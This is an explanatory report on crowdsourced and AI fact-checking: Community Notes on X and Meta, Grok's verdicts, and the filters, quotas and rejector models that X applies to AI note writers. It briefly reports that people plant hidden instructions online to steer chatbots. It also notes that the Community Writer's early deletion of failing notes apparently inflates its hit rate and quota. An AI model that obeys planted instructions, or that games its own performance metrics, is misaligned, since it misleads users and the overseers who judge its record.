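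Professionals are not an obvious solution to this problem. Chuai and colleagues write that a thorough investigation often takes them many hours or even days, and that volunteers tend to be faster. Ordinary replies are faster still. In a study of 2.2 million posts cited by Mohammadi and colleagues, 99.3% of the misleading posts received a debunking reply within two hours, while notes took about 24 hours on average. But nobody vets a reply before it appears, and readers can easily miss it among hundreds of others.

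### Coverage

By January 2025, contributors had written 1.6 million notes on about a million posts. Mohammadi and colleagues found that 8.3% of the notes had reached Helpful status and 87.7% still had the status Needs More Ratings. Of the posts with at least one proposed note, 13.55% had a Helpful one at some point. The post with the most notes, Donald Trump's August 2023 post of his mugshot, attracted 90, and none of them reached Helpful status.

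Little has changed since then. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford have updated their 2025 paper, *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, with data to June 1, 2026. Of the notes written since January 2024, 9.4% had Helpful status and 87.1% had Needs More Ratings status. The share of Helpful notes has broadly declined since May 2024. Truong and colleagues report that it peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and was 8.2% in May 2025.

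These percentages make the program look somewhat less successful than it is, because they include notes in which contributors argue that a post needs no correction. X never shows such notes to the public, and they make up about 27% of the total. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti left them out and found that 11.97% of the remaining notes had Helpful status by March 2025. Some of the notes without that status were presumably poor, and X was right to withhold them.

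By March 2025, X users had asked for a note on 1.91 million posts, and contributors had proposed one for only 12.5% of them. Most of the posts had a single request, so many may not have needed a correction. But even among posts with at least five requests, only 17.1% ended up with a Helpful note.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared. This was more likely for notes on posts about politics or health, and less likely for those on posts about science or the economy. Some of these reversals may correct an early mistake and others may remove a good note, but the overall figure does not separate the two.

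### Why polarizing posts go without notes

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti explain most thoroughly which posts stay uncorrected. They compared 13 countries using all the data X had released by March 2025, which included 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. They estimated each account's political position from the members of parliament it followed, without using the notes data. That position predicted fairly well which side of X's rater line the notes on the account's posts would fall on, even in countries as different as Japan, Brazil and Poland.

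Because a note needs approval from both sides, the posts over which they disagree most are the hardest to correct. The pattern was the same in all four national elections that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined:

| Election | Election notes with Helpful status | All notes in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
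| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Notes about scams, fraud and impersonation did far better, with 39% reaching Helpful status. Few people of any political camp defend a scam.

The differences between accounts are even larger. Of Elon Musk's posts with proposed notes, about 3% received a Helpful one. For Kamala Harris's campaign account, the share was below 0.1%. Both figures are probably too low, because they cover only posts that were still online in March 2025, and authors had deleted 33.4% of posts with a Helpful note but only 15.1% of the others. The election comparison avoids this bias because it uses the text of the notes, which stays available after the author deletes the post.

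Ratings alone don't show how many of the withheld election notes were accurate. Some may have been withheld because they were weak or partisan. The notes on the Los Angeles vote count show that accurate notes can be withheld too, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

Professionals have an advantage on such posts because they don't need both camps to agree before they publish a verdict. Meta gave up part of this advantage by exempting politicians from fact-checking. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti recommend that platforms compare both approaches on contested election posts before replacing one with the other.

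### Meta's notes

Meta has already replaced fact-checks with Community Notes in the United States. When the company announced in September 2026 that it would extend the notes program to sixteen Latin American countries, it said that the daily volume of notes in the US was double that of the earlier fact-checks. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, accepts that this may be true but shows that the notes cover different claims. He found a corrective note on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. The posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

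The figure was 20.5% for posts on X that AFP had fact-checked. The other coverage figures count notes without establishing whether the posts needed them, but this comparison avoids that problem because a professional had already judged the posts. It still depends on which posts AFP chose to check. X's figure also includes notes by AI writers, so the difference can't be credited entirely to human volunteers. Meta told Mantzarlis that its program was newer than X's and needed time to get established.

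In the month before the midterms, Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes that Meta had shown on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. He used an AI model to sort them by subject, checked 5% of the results by hand and agreed with 90% of those. About a quarter (1,669) concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, so in this respect the new program covers more than the old one did. Many other notes offered only opinions or unnecessary context.

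Meta says it publishes about 240 notes a day across all three platforms. According to a 2025 company figure cited by Truong and colleagues, about 6% of proposed notes are ever shown, a lower share than on X. Outsiders can't test either number properly. The Oversight Board said in March 2026 that Meta had promised to release data comparable to X's, but in November the company was still publishing only a page with about 40 Helpful notes from the previous day. Mantzarlis obtained the larger set through a data feed behind that page. That set contains no rejected or undecided notes, so it can't show whether Meta's algorithm withholds election notes as often as X's does.

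### How volunteers rely on professionals

Volunteers sometimes cite professional fact-checks as evidence, though comparisons between crowds and professionals tend to treat them as alternatives. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, examined the links in 664,000 English-language notes written up to January 2025, after removing notes about spam and notes arguing that a post was not misleading. At least 5% of these notes linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes with Helpful status and 1% among those with Not Helpful status.

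Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a lower overall share, 3.5%, but they looked at notes in all languages and used a different list of fact-checking sites. In the US, 21.3% of the notes that cited fact-checkers reached Helpful status, well above the average. The rate was 26.9% when the writer had a right-leaning rating pattern, which is a little surprising because many Republicans call fact-checkers biased. One possible reason is that conservatives who cite a fact-check are often correcting their own side, which may make the note easier for both sides to accept.

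Notes that link to a fact-check may succeed because of the claims they address rather than the link. Fact-checkers publish on claims for which they have found good evidence, and a note on such a claim would be more likely to succeed whatever it cited. Borenstein and colleagues nonetheless conclude that volunteers cannot produce high-quality notes independently of professional fact-checking. This is too strong as a claim about all notes, because 93% of the Helpful notes in their data contained no link to a fact-checker. News outlets are a much more common source, and notes on scams or old photographs often need only a link to the original.

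The conclusion that volunteers depend on fact-checkers is more convincing for complicated claims. Notes on posts tied to a broader narrative or conspiracy theory were about twice as likely to cite a fact-checker as other sources. A volunteer can't refute a whole conspiracy theory in a few lines, but can link to an article that does. Counting citations understates this dependence, because a writer can learn the answer from a fact-check and then link to the document it quotes.

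If platforms stop paying fact-checkers, volunteers may lose evidence on the subjects where they most need it. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) argues for this and other reasons that notes should complement professional fact-checking. Volunteers also work unpaid and without training, and they may face violent or abusive material without the psychological support that professionals receive.

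### Will the volunteers stay?

Because volunteers can leave at any time, the program needs either loyal contributors or a steady supply of new ones. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that after the program opened worldwide in 2024, about 40,000 people a month wrote at least one note, and about 605,000 a month wrote or rated notes. The number of writers had grown quickly until then because X kept admitting new countries, which it can no longer do.

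Writers are leaving sooner. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later. This fell to 34% for those who started in the first half of 2024 and 31% for the second half. Since 2024, the top 1% of writers have produced 36% of all Helpful notes, although AI writers probably account for some of this concentration.

An obvious explanation is that people give up when nobody sees their work. To test it, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared newcomers whose first note scored just above the threshold for Helpful status with those whose first note scored just below it. Chance largely decides which side of the threshold such notes land on, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Newcomers were 9.6 percentage points more likely to write another note if X had shown their first one, but the margin of error ran from −3.3 to +23.5 points, so the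 effect could be large or nonexistent.

During a short outage in May 2025, no notes were visible anywhere on X, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. This suggests that visibility matters to some people, but more than half kept contributing without it, perhaps because they had not noticed the outage.

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues suggest that AI may also affect participation. They cite Zhou and Hou, who found that engagement with Community Notes decreased when X introduced Grok, which gives users another way to check a post.

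## How well does AI do when it decides alone?

Since March 2025, X users who doubt a post have been able to ask Grok about it instead of waiting for volunteers. They tag the chatbot in a reply and ask something like "is this true?", and its answer appears publicly under their question without a person approving it first. In the best available comparison, Grok's verdicts matched those of professional fact-checkers about as often as the professionals matched each other. But chatbots still make crude mistakes about images, video and breaking news.

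### Asking Grok

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted more than 1.5 million English-language fact-check requests on X between February and September 2025. Users sent them to Grok and to Perplexity, a competing AI service with its own X account. Indicator, a news site, reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

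*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) took a 10% sample of the fact-checking requests that users sent Grok in January and February 2026. Grok typically replied within about a minute. Of the posts it answered about, it called 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% and declined to judge 2.1%. About a quarter of the requests seemed to be rhetorical or contained no question, since people also tag the chatbot to mock a poster.

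Grok can't answer until someone asks, and that wait is much longer than the time Grok takes to reply. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025. Users who wanted to verify a claim asked a median of six hours after the post appeared, about 15 hours before the first Helpful note on a typical post that received one. However, Grok's replies mostly inform the person who asked, and the median reply had only 44 views. A note reaches everyone who sees the post after the note appears.

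Grok covers far more posts than Community Notes does. X had shown a note on only 3.3% of the questioned posts in Wack and Warren's sample. Grok can also reply that a post is accurate, whereas X never shows notes that defend a post, though contributors wrote 2,981 of them on posts in the sample.

### How often the answers agree

Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. According to Wack and Warren, who cite the September 2026 revision of the study, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap was larger in an earlier version with 100 posts, 54.5% against 64.0%, so the comparison depends on which posts are chosen.

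These figures don't mean that Grok was wrong about 42% of the posts, because the professionals disagreed almost as often. But Grok's mistakes may have been more serious than theirs. For example, a chatbot might take a fake photograph for a real one, while two fact-checkers might only disagree about whether a claim is false or misleading.

Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity gave a post the same rating 52.6% of the time and opposite ratings (one true, one false) 13.6% of the time. When Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model check a sample of Grok's verdicts, it agreed with 84.2% of the "true" verdicts and 79.8% of the "false" ones. These percentages are higher partly because they leave out Grok's mixed verdicts and any claim the Perplexity model could not resolve.

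Grok's agreement with notes is similar. Wack and Warren's figures imply that, among posts where X showed a note and Grok gave a definite verdict, Grok called about 80% false. Some of the other cases are not real disagreements, because more than a third of the notes on posts that Grok called true dealt with framing, missing context or details and did not dispute the main claim. X showed about 94% of these notes only after someone had first asked Grok about the post, so Grok was rarely repeating a public note.

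### Who asks, and who believes the answer

Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties more often questioned posts by Republicans, and both chatbots more often rated those posts inaccurate.

The same team showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans in a survey experiment. The fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their political party, but this did not happen when they knew it came from Perplexity.

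*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested political slant more directly, using two chatbots built on GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning outlets and was told to reflect left-leaning views, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. Across 705 participants, both chatbots reduced trust in false headlines and increased trust in true ones, even among people with opposing politics. Politics mattered mainly when a chatbot confirmed a true headline and both the chatbot and the headline favored the side the participant opposed. In that case, trust rose less.

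Participants also changed their trust when the chatbot's answer was wrong or inconclusive, so the chatbot's persuasiveness is an advantage only if its answers are usually right.

Republicans do not seem to reject AI fact-checks in general. In September 2025, Isolde Hegemann ran an experiment with 1,450 Republicans using a simulated social media feed. AI fact-checks and Community Notes both reduced engagement with misleading political posts more than independent fact-checkers did.

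### Where the pipeline fails

An automated checker typically extracts a claim from the post, searches for evidence, weighs the sources, reaches a verdict and explains it. *Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation* (Zhou, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes a research system called MUSE that works this way.

Extracting the claim is hard when a post is vague or depends on a picture. *GitSearch* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lists what is missing, unclear or in dispute before it searches. The system still had the most trouble with vague references. For a post like "FIRED.", the systems tested in the paper detected that context was missing but did not identify the claim. MUSE also has to turn pictures into text. An ordinary captioning model might describe an image only as "a list of banned books in Florida",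 omitting the titles a checker would need. MUSE therefore adds tools that read text in images and recognize public figures, but it can't process video.

The British fact-checking organization Full Fact found that chatbots often misidentify images and video. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about circulating claims just before publishing their own articles. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. Grok, for example, mistook a video of a fire in Glasgow for an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv. Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so the error rate can't be calculated. Google objected that the trial used outdated models through a developer channel. OpenAI pointed out that the reporters had supplied links to posts instead of the image and video files.

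A search can also return accurate reports that don't settle whether a claim is true. In the first days of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video appeared to show buildings in Tel Aviv collapsing. Grok called it real and cited coverage of the conflict by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). But a report that a city is under attack can't show that a particular video is genuine.

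In other cases the evidence exists but the AI system can't open it. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organizations blocked the programs that AI services use to read websites, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did. Grok uses fact-checks when it can find them. ASL19, which runs the Persian-language fact-checking site Factnameh, counted 560 mentions of the site in Grok's replies during the first 40 days of the 2026 war in the Middle East.

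A checker then has to decide which pages to trust. MUSE uses published ratings of news outlets and starts with those rated most factual and least biased. General chatbots vary more in the sources they use. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested four of them on 100 claims and found that Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited unreliable ones more often on sensitive topics. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims then in the news. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

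ASL19 warns that people already plant content and hidden instructions online to steer chatbots toward particular sources. Chatbots can also rely on bad sources that nobody planted. *That's Nonsense*, a debunking site, describes such a case in *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"*. Grok misdated October 2025 footage to 2017 and cited a Community Note as evidence. The note was a proposal that raters had not approved, but Grok presented it as an established correction.

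A checker should decline to give a verdict when the evidence is weak. Grok declined on only 2.1% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. The Perplexity model could not resolve about 11% of the claims on which Grok had given a definite verdict. This suggests Grok sometimes guesses, although the Perplexity model may have found less evidence.

DFRLab found that Grok declined to judge one disputed claim but guessed about another. When users asked whether an Iranian general was an Israeli asset living safely in Israel, Grok consistently answered, in more than 170 replies, that it could not verify this. But when they asked about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, its 312 replies contradicted each other, sometimes within the same minute. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of the replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Others placed the scene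 in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.

Readers often can't check the verdict from the explanation. Only 30.4% of Grok's replies in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. References can also be unreliable. Zhou and colleagues found that 43% of the references from GPT-5.5 without MUSE's search tools either did not open or did not support the text, compared with 2% for MUSE. To guard against invented links, GitSearch turns off web search for the final draft and tells the model to cite only addresses from the evidence it has already collected.

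### Tests on past posts

A carefully designed system can do better than Grok's replies. Zhou and colleagues tested one such system, MUSE, on 247 posts from 2021 to 2023, each with one highly rated Community Note and one average note. To keep the comparison fair, they limited MUSE to web pages older than the post. Ten people with fact-checking experience graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them.

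MUSE scored 8.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.3 for the highly rated notes and 5.2 for the average ones. It still scored 8.0 on posts for which it had cited no related fact-check, so it was not just summarizing professionals' work. The graders judged 74% of its responses completely factual, compared with 59% of the highly rated notes, but about a quarter of its responses still contained something they did not accept as fully factual. Not all of the highly rated notes were good enough for X, which requires a helpfulness score of about 0.40, because the cutoff for this group was 0.35.

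Singh and colleagues tested GitSearch on 488 posts about US politics from May to September 2025. Two graders compared its notes with human-written Helpful notes on 100 of the posts and preferred GitSearch's 69% of the time. Its main advantage was fuller context, and the two sets of notes did not differ significantly in factual accuracy. The graders also preferred GitSearch in 59% of comparisons with the same model using an ordinary web search, so planning the search seems to help.

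These results probably overstate how well GitSearch performs. It searched the web long after the human writers had finished, so it could have used later reporting. An AI judge rated its notes on the oldest month of posts most helpful, which is consistent with an advantage from hindsight. Each grader also judged a separate set of 50 posts, so no second person checked any of the judgments.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, found much weaker performance on a stricter task. They asked 15 models to reproduce PolitiFact's verdicts on more than 6,000 claims, using its six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Without outside help, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and wrong labels. Reasoning made little difference and web search helped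 moderately, but giving models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised the best score to 0.90.

The study is better evidence for the value of existing fact-checks than for what AI can do today. The summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so the high score mostly shows that a model can find and apply an answer a professional has already written. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, are also well behind current ones.

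Expert grading has limits too. Zhou and colleagues' graders agreed only moderately on overall quality and less on several other measures. They also judged the text without assessing whether people on opposing sides would accept it.

Zhou and colleagues showed posts and responses to 988 Americans. Reading MUSE's response raised people's belief that a post was misleading from 4.5 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale, while human-written notes had no significant effect. But MUSE did not have the large lead in readers' trust that it had in experts' ratings. Readers rated its responses 8% more trustworthy than average notes, and the best human-written notes 10% more trustworthy. None of the responses changed people's intention to share the posts, and the survey did not measure whether the new beliefs lasted.

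### When most posts are accurate

It is hard to tell from these tests how often a checker would flag accurate posts. Suppose a platform runs a checker on a million posts, of which 1% are misleading. The checker has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95% of misleading posts, and 95% specificity, meaning that it leaves 95% of accurate posts unflagged. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 misleading posts, but it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 accurate ones, so only about one in six flagged posts is misleading.

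The same checker looks much better if misleading posts are more common:

| Misleading posts per million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 100,000 (10%) | 95,000 | 45,000 | 68% |
| 500,000 (50%) | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |

The last row best matches what happens when users ask Grok about posts they doubt. Of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample on which Grok gave a definite verdict, it judged about half false. Checking only the posts that users ask about therefore prevents many of the false alarms that would come from scanning every post. The table may still be too optimistic for this case, because the posts that people question are probably harder to judge than the average post.

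If 1% of posts are misleading, the checker would need a specificity of about 99% for half of its flags to be correct. Neither MUSE nor GitSearch has been shown to reach this level. Only 3% of the posts in the MUSE test, about seven, were fully accurate and not misleading. Even if MUSE made no mistakes on those seven, its false-alarm rate could still be about one in three. Every post in GitSearch's test already had a Helpful note, so that test can't measure specificity.

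### Should the verdict be final?

The main arguments for automation are speed and coverage. MUSE needs about two minutes and 20 cents per post, so a platform could check far more posts with it than volunteers can. It also doesn't need political camps to agree, an advantage that would have helped with the Los Angeles vote count. A model could in principle apply the same standard to every post, whoever wrote it, although Grok's replies about the airport video show that models don't always do so.

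One problem with relying on AI is that different models' errors can be correlated. If three checkers each misjudge 5% of posts, independently of one another, a majority vote is wrong on only about 0.7%. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong on 5%. Full Fact found several shared mistakes. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and two Gemini models all identified an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. Adding more models therefore gives less protection than it seems to, especially if they read the same web pages.

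People can request a review of a Community Note on their post, but not of a reply from Grok. They can argue with Grok or ask again, but no independent person has to reconsider the answer. The lack of review matters less for a reply that 44 people see than for a label that the platform puts on the post itself.

AI fact-checks persuade people from both parties, which weakens the objection that AI decisions lack legitimacy. But when people know a fact-check comes from Grok, their response divides by party, and the company that makes Grok also controls the platform. Using human raters at least gives people on both sides a part in the decision.

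The strongest objection to replacing people is that automated answers depend on their work. Grok's replies about the airport video became more accurate after volunteers corrected the post, and it cited their note 67 times. Full Fact also saw chatbots give corrected answers after it published its articles. Renault and colleagues found that the number of proposed notes fell substantially after Grok's launch, though they could not establish that the chatbot caused the fall. If it did, automated verification is reducing the supply of evidence that improves its answers.

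## How does a system work in which AI drafts and people decide?

X's current system tries to combine the speed and coverage of AI with decisions by human raters. Li and colleagues set out its underlying principle in 2025, which is that both people and language models may write notes, but only people may rate them. All notes go into one pool, and the bridging algorithm scores them the same way whether a person or a model wrote them.

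Li and colleagues expected people and models to write different kinds of notes well. A model can quickly combine information that is already on the web. People do better with breaking news and niche subjects, and they can often tell how readers will understand an ambiguous post. They can also write about subjects that the models overlook.

X's rules closely follow the principle that AI drafts and people decide. When the pilot began, Analytics India Magazine reported that AI writers could not rate notes. BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts* lists "fairness" among X's principles for AI writers, meaning AI-written notes must meet the same standard as human ones. But leaving the decision to people covers only the final step. Before a rater sees an AI-written note, software has already chosen the post, written the text and thrown out other drafts. Miller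 and colleagues describe how these earlier steps worked in June 2026.

### Getting admitted

Almost anyone can register an AI writer. It needs its own X account, which must have a verified email address and phone number and must not already belong to a Community Notes contributor. The developer's software can then use the interface to request candidate posts, have a draft scored, submit or delete notes, and look up how raters responded.

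Raters don't see a new writer's notes until its 50 most recent practice notes pass three automated checks:

- At least 95% of the notes must contain links that open.
- At least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse, so only one of the 50 may fail.
- Enough of the notes must score well on ClaimOpinion, a small language model that X trained on past notes and ratings. It predicts whether raters will think that a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion.

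For the third check, X compares the practice notes with notes that reached Helpful status. At least 30% of the practice notes must score above the bottom fifth of those Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score as low as the bottom twentieth. This standard is lenient, because if a writer's notes scored exactly like past Helpful notes, 80% would score above the bottom fifth and only 5% would score as low as the bottom twentieth.

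None of these checks tests accuracy, so a false note could pass all of them if it is polite, stays on the subject and links to a working page. The checks also reject few of the writers that complete them. By the time of the paper, 65 accounts had begun the process and 52 had submitted at least 50 notes. Five of those 52 failed, all on ClaimOpinion. Of the 47 that passed, 32 had published at least one note for rating, and 19 of these were still active.

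### Which posts an AI writer can work on

X fills the feeds for AI writers with posts that its users seem to doubt. The clearest sign of doubt is a formal request for a note. X also counts indirect signs, such as a reply that asks Grok whether the post is true, and considers how a user's earlier requests turned out.

| Feed | Minimum sign of doubt | Posts per day | Median age of the posts | Share of posts with a human-written Helpful note that the feed included |
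|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests, strongest demand | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | One indirect sign | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

A post usually enters the XXL feed first and reaches the smaller feeds as more people question it. A tenth of the posts in the XXL feed were at most nine minutes old when they arrived. But most posts in this feed will never receive a Helpful note, so a writer that responds to all of them will usually fail.

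X therefore opens the larger feeds only to writers with a good record. To get beyond the Small feed, a writer needs at least 100 notes and a hit rate of at least 5%, and no more than 10% of its notes can have Not Helpful status. For the XXL feed, it also needs at least 100 more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones over the past 90 days.

These rules slow down new AI writers. The median post in the Small feed is ten hours old, so these writers will often be correcting posts that have already done most of their spreading.

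Even the XXL feed missed about 27% of the posts that received a Helpful note from a human writer. If nobody questions a misleading post in a way that X detects, AI writers cannot correct it.

### How many notes it may write

X also sets a daily quota for each AI writer. The quota rises with the writer's hit rate, which is Helpful notes minus Not Helpful notes, divided by all notes counted. X calculates the rate over the last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so a writer doesn't lose quota because few people saw a post.

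Suppose a writer has 15 Helpful and 3 Not Helpful notes among 100 counted notes. Its hit rate is (15 − 3) / 100, or 12%. For hit rates between 10% and 15%, the daily quota is 50 + 3,000 × (hit rate − 10%), so this writer may submit 50 + 3,000 × 0.02 = 110 notes a day.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 12% | 110 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

A separate rule limits growth by capping the quota at five times the writer's average daily output over the past 30 days, so a writer that has averaged 10 notes a day gets 50 for now, even with a hit rate of 12%. New writers start with 10 a day. If raters reject at least three of a writer's last five decided notes, its quota drops to five a day, and if they reject at least eight of the last ten, it drops to two.

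The quota rewards writers for choosing posts on which raters are likely to agree. During the 2024 US election, 6.9% of election notes and 14.7% of all notes were rated Helpful. A writer with a hit rate of 6.9% would be allowed 28 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 14.7% would be allowed 191. A developer who builds a bot for elections, as DiResta did, accepts a much smaller quota to work on a subject where corrections may matter more.

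Human writers don't have to meet this standard. Among their notes with a decision or at least ten ratings, 10.4% had Helpful status and 9.0% had Not Helpful status. The difference is a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that rate could write five notes a day, the lowest daily limit.

### Inside the Community Writer

The Community Writer is the largest user of the interface. Although X's team runs it, Miller and colleagues state that it has no private access to posts or ratings and is subject to the same admission checks and quota as other AI writers. It combines several models, each with a narrow task.

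The Notable Post Model, a small neural network, picks the posts by estimating how likely each one is to receive a Helpful note. It uses the post's content, its views, likes and replies, and its author's history, including how earlier notes on that author's posts fared. To train the model, the team labeled posts from the feeds by whether any note on them had reached Helpful status.

With these labels, the model learns on which posts raters have approved a note, rather than which posts are misleading. A note effectively needs ten ratings to reach Helpful status, so the model learns to skip posts that few people will see. It may also learn to skip misleading posts on polarizing subjects, because most notes on those have failed to reach that status. A skipped post has one fewer chance of receiving a Helpful note, so some of the model's low estimates could be partly self-fulfilling.

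The remaining posts wait in queues that put the newest first and give priority to the smallest feeds and the highest estimates. When the system falls behind, it mainly delays older posts.

Two language models then research each post. Grok 4.20, a general-purpose model, follows detailed instructions, which include considering whether the post is misleading and whether readers would care about the error before drafting anything. CN Grok, a version of Grok further trained on Community Notes data, needs only a short prompt, which includes the X posts that users most often suggested as sources when requesting a note.

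Both models can search the web and X, open pages and examine images. They can also decline to write if the post needs no correction or they can't find a good source. Each writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion selects the best one from each model. If both selected drafts pass all the later checks, the Community Writer submits CN Grok's. On a random 10% of posts, it may submit the other model's draft too.

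Outside developers have come up with similar designs. DiResta's bot uses several models to choose posts, draft notes and check each other's output. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Nathan Young (2025) planned to add better filters for bad notes and to have his bot search by keywords instead of the post's own text, because that text is often biased or confusing for a model.

### The four rejectors

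Four more models, which the team calls rejectors, look for drafts that are likely to fail:

- The Helpfulness Rejector is another specially trained version of Grok. It predicts whether a note will reach Helpful status, and the Community Writer applies its predictions less strictly to posts for which many users want a note.
- The Recent Context Rejector compares a draft with the Community Writer's 100 latest Helpful notes and with 100 recent notes that failed. It rejects a draft only if it finds a specific pattern that the failures share.
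- The Screenshot Rejector checks notes on posts with images or video, using screenshots of the post and of every page the note cites. If a note says that a photograph comes from an earlier event, that exact photograph has to appear on a cited page. A draft that fails this check gets three more attempts and has to pass all of them.
- The Revision Rejector applies only if the Community Writer already has a note on the post. It looks for new claims, better sources or a clearer argument, and discards a new version that is too similar to the old one.

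The Screenshot Rejector is the only one whose main job is to compare a note with its evidence. Its matching rule addresses mistakes like the one Grok made about the AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. But a note on a post without media never goes through this check.

ClaimOpinion and the Helpfulness Rejector both predict what raters will approve, so they may pass a wrong note that raters would probably accept. For most notes, accuracy depends on how well the writing models did their research and on whether raters catch mistakes. The Helpfulness Rejector can use the same search tools as the writing models, so it may catch some errors. But it is also a version of Grok, so it may miss the same errors they do.

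### Second attempts and deletions

The Community Writer sometimes processes a post before much evidence is available. If it first processed the post within 45 minutes of publication, it can try again 45 minutes later, when more users may have reacted or suggested sources. If it has submitted a note that has not reached Helpful status, it writes possible replacements after one hour and after three hours. In June, these revisions led to a new submission on 1,363 posts and a Helpful note on 78 of them.

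The last model determines when to delete a note. It uses the number of helpful, somewhat helpful and not helpful ratings, and the reasons raters selected. X supplies these counts separately for raters on each side of the main line of disagreement and for those in the middle, which shows whether a note is gaining support from both sides. Every 60 seconds, the Community Writer checks for new ratings and deletes notes that are unlikely to reach Helpful status. It can delete a note after three ratings if the model's confidence is very high, or after five under its normal standard.

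Deletion saves raters from spending time on a note that will probably fail. Together with the earlier filters, it helps explain why the Community Writer supplied 41% of proposed notes in June but received only 22% of the ratings. However, three or four people are a small sample, and a note that started badly might have recovered with more ratings if the software hadn't deleted it.

Early deletion also seems to protect the writer's quota. X still includes a deleted note in the total when it calculates the hit rate, but apparently doesn't subtract it from the Helpful notes if the writer deletes it before it gets Not Helpful status. In the example above, deleting the three failing notes in time would raise the hit rate from 12% to 15% and the quota from 110 notes a day to 200.

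Any AI writer can delete its own notes, but only those that meet the 90-day standard for the XXL feed can see ratings as they arrive. Newcomers therefore can't use this method.

### What reaches the raters

The effect of all these filters is easiest to see in the XXL feed. From June 2 to 29, 2026, the Community Writer processed it as follows:

| Stage | Posts | Share of the previous stage | What decides |
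|---|---|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 | | Users' signs of doubt |
| Kept for writing | 116,649 | 17.1% | Notable Post Model |
| With a draft | 76,787 | 65.8% | The two writing models |
| With a submitted note | 8,981 | 11.7% | ClaimOpinion and the rejectors |
| With a Helpful note | 946 | 10.5% | Human raters, unless the software deletes the note first |

About one post in 720 received a Helpful note from this process. Raters could judge its notes on only 8,981 posts, or 1.3% of the feed, because AI had already screened out the other 98.7%. People decide which notes the public sees, but they choose only among those that pass the AI filters.

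Many of the discarded posts needed no correction, since one person asking Grok about a post is enough to put it in this feed. But the filters also discard some posts that could have received good notes. Before the Notable Post Model made its selection, the feed included 73.4% of the posts on which human writers earned a Helpful note. Afterward, it included 55.8%. The model removed 83% of all posts in the feed, including about a quarter of those with a Helpful note from a human writer.

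The rejectors' mistakes are harder to measure because raters never see rejected drafts. On about 67,800 posts, the models wrote at least one draft but submitted nothing, and nobody knows how many of those drafts raters would have approved. X could find out by sending a small random sample of rejected drafts to raters. This would take some of the raters' time, but it would show whether the rejectors treat some subjects or political views worse than others.

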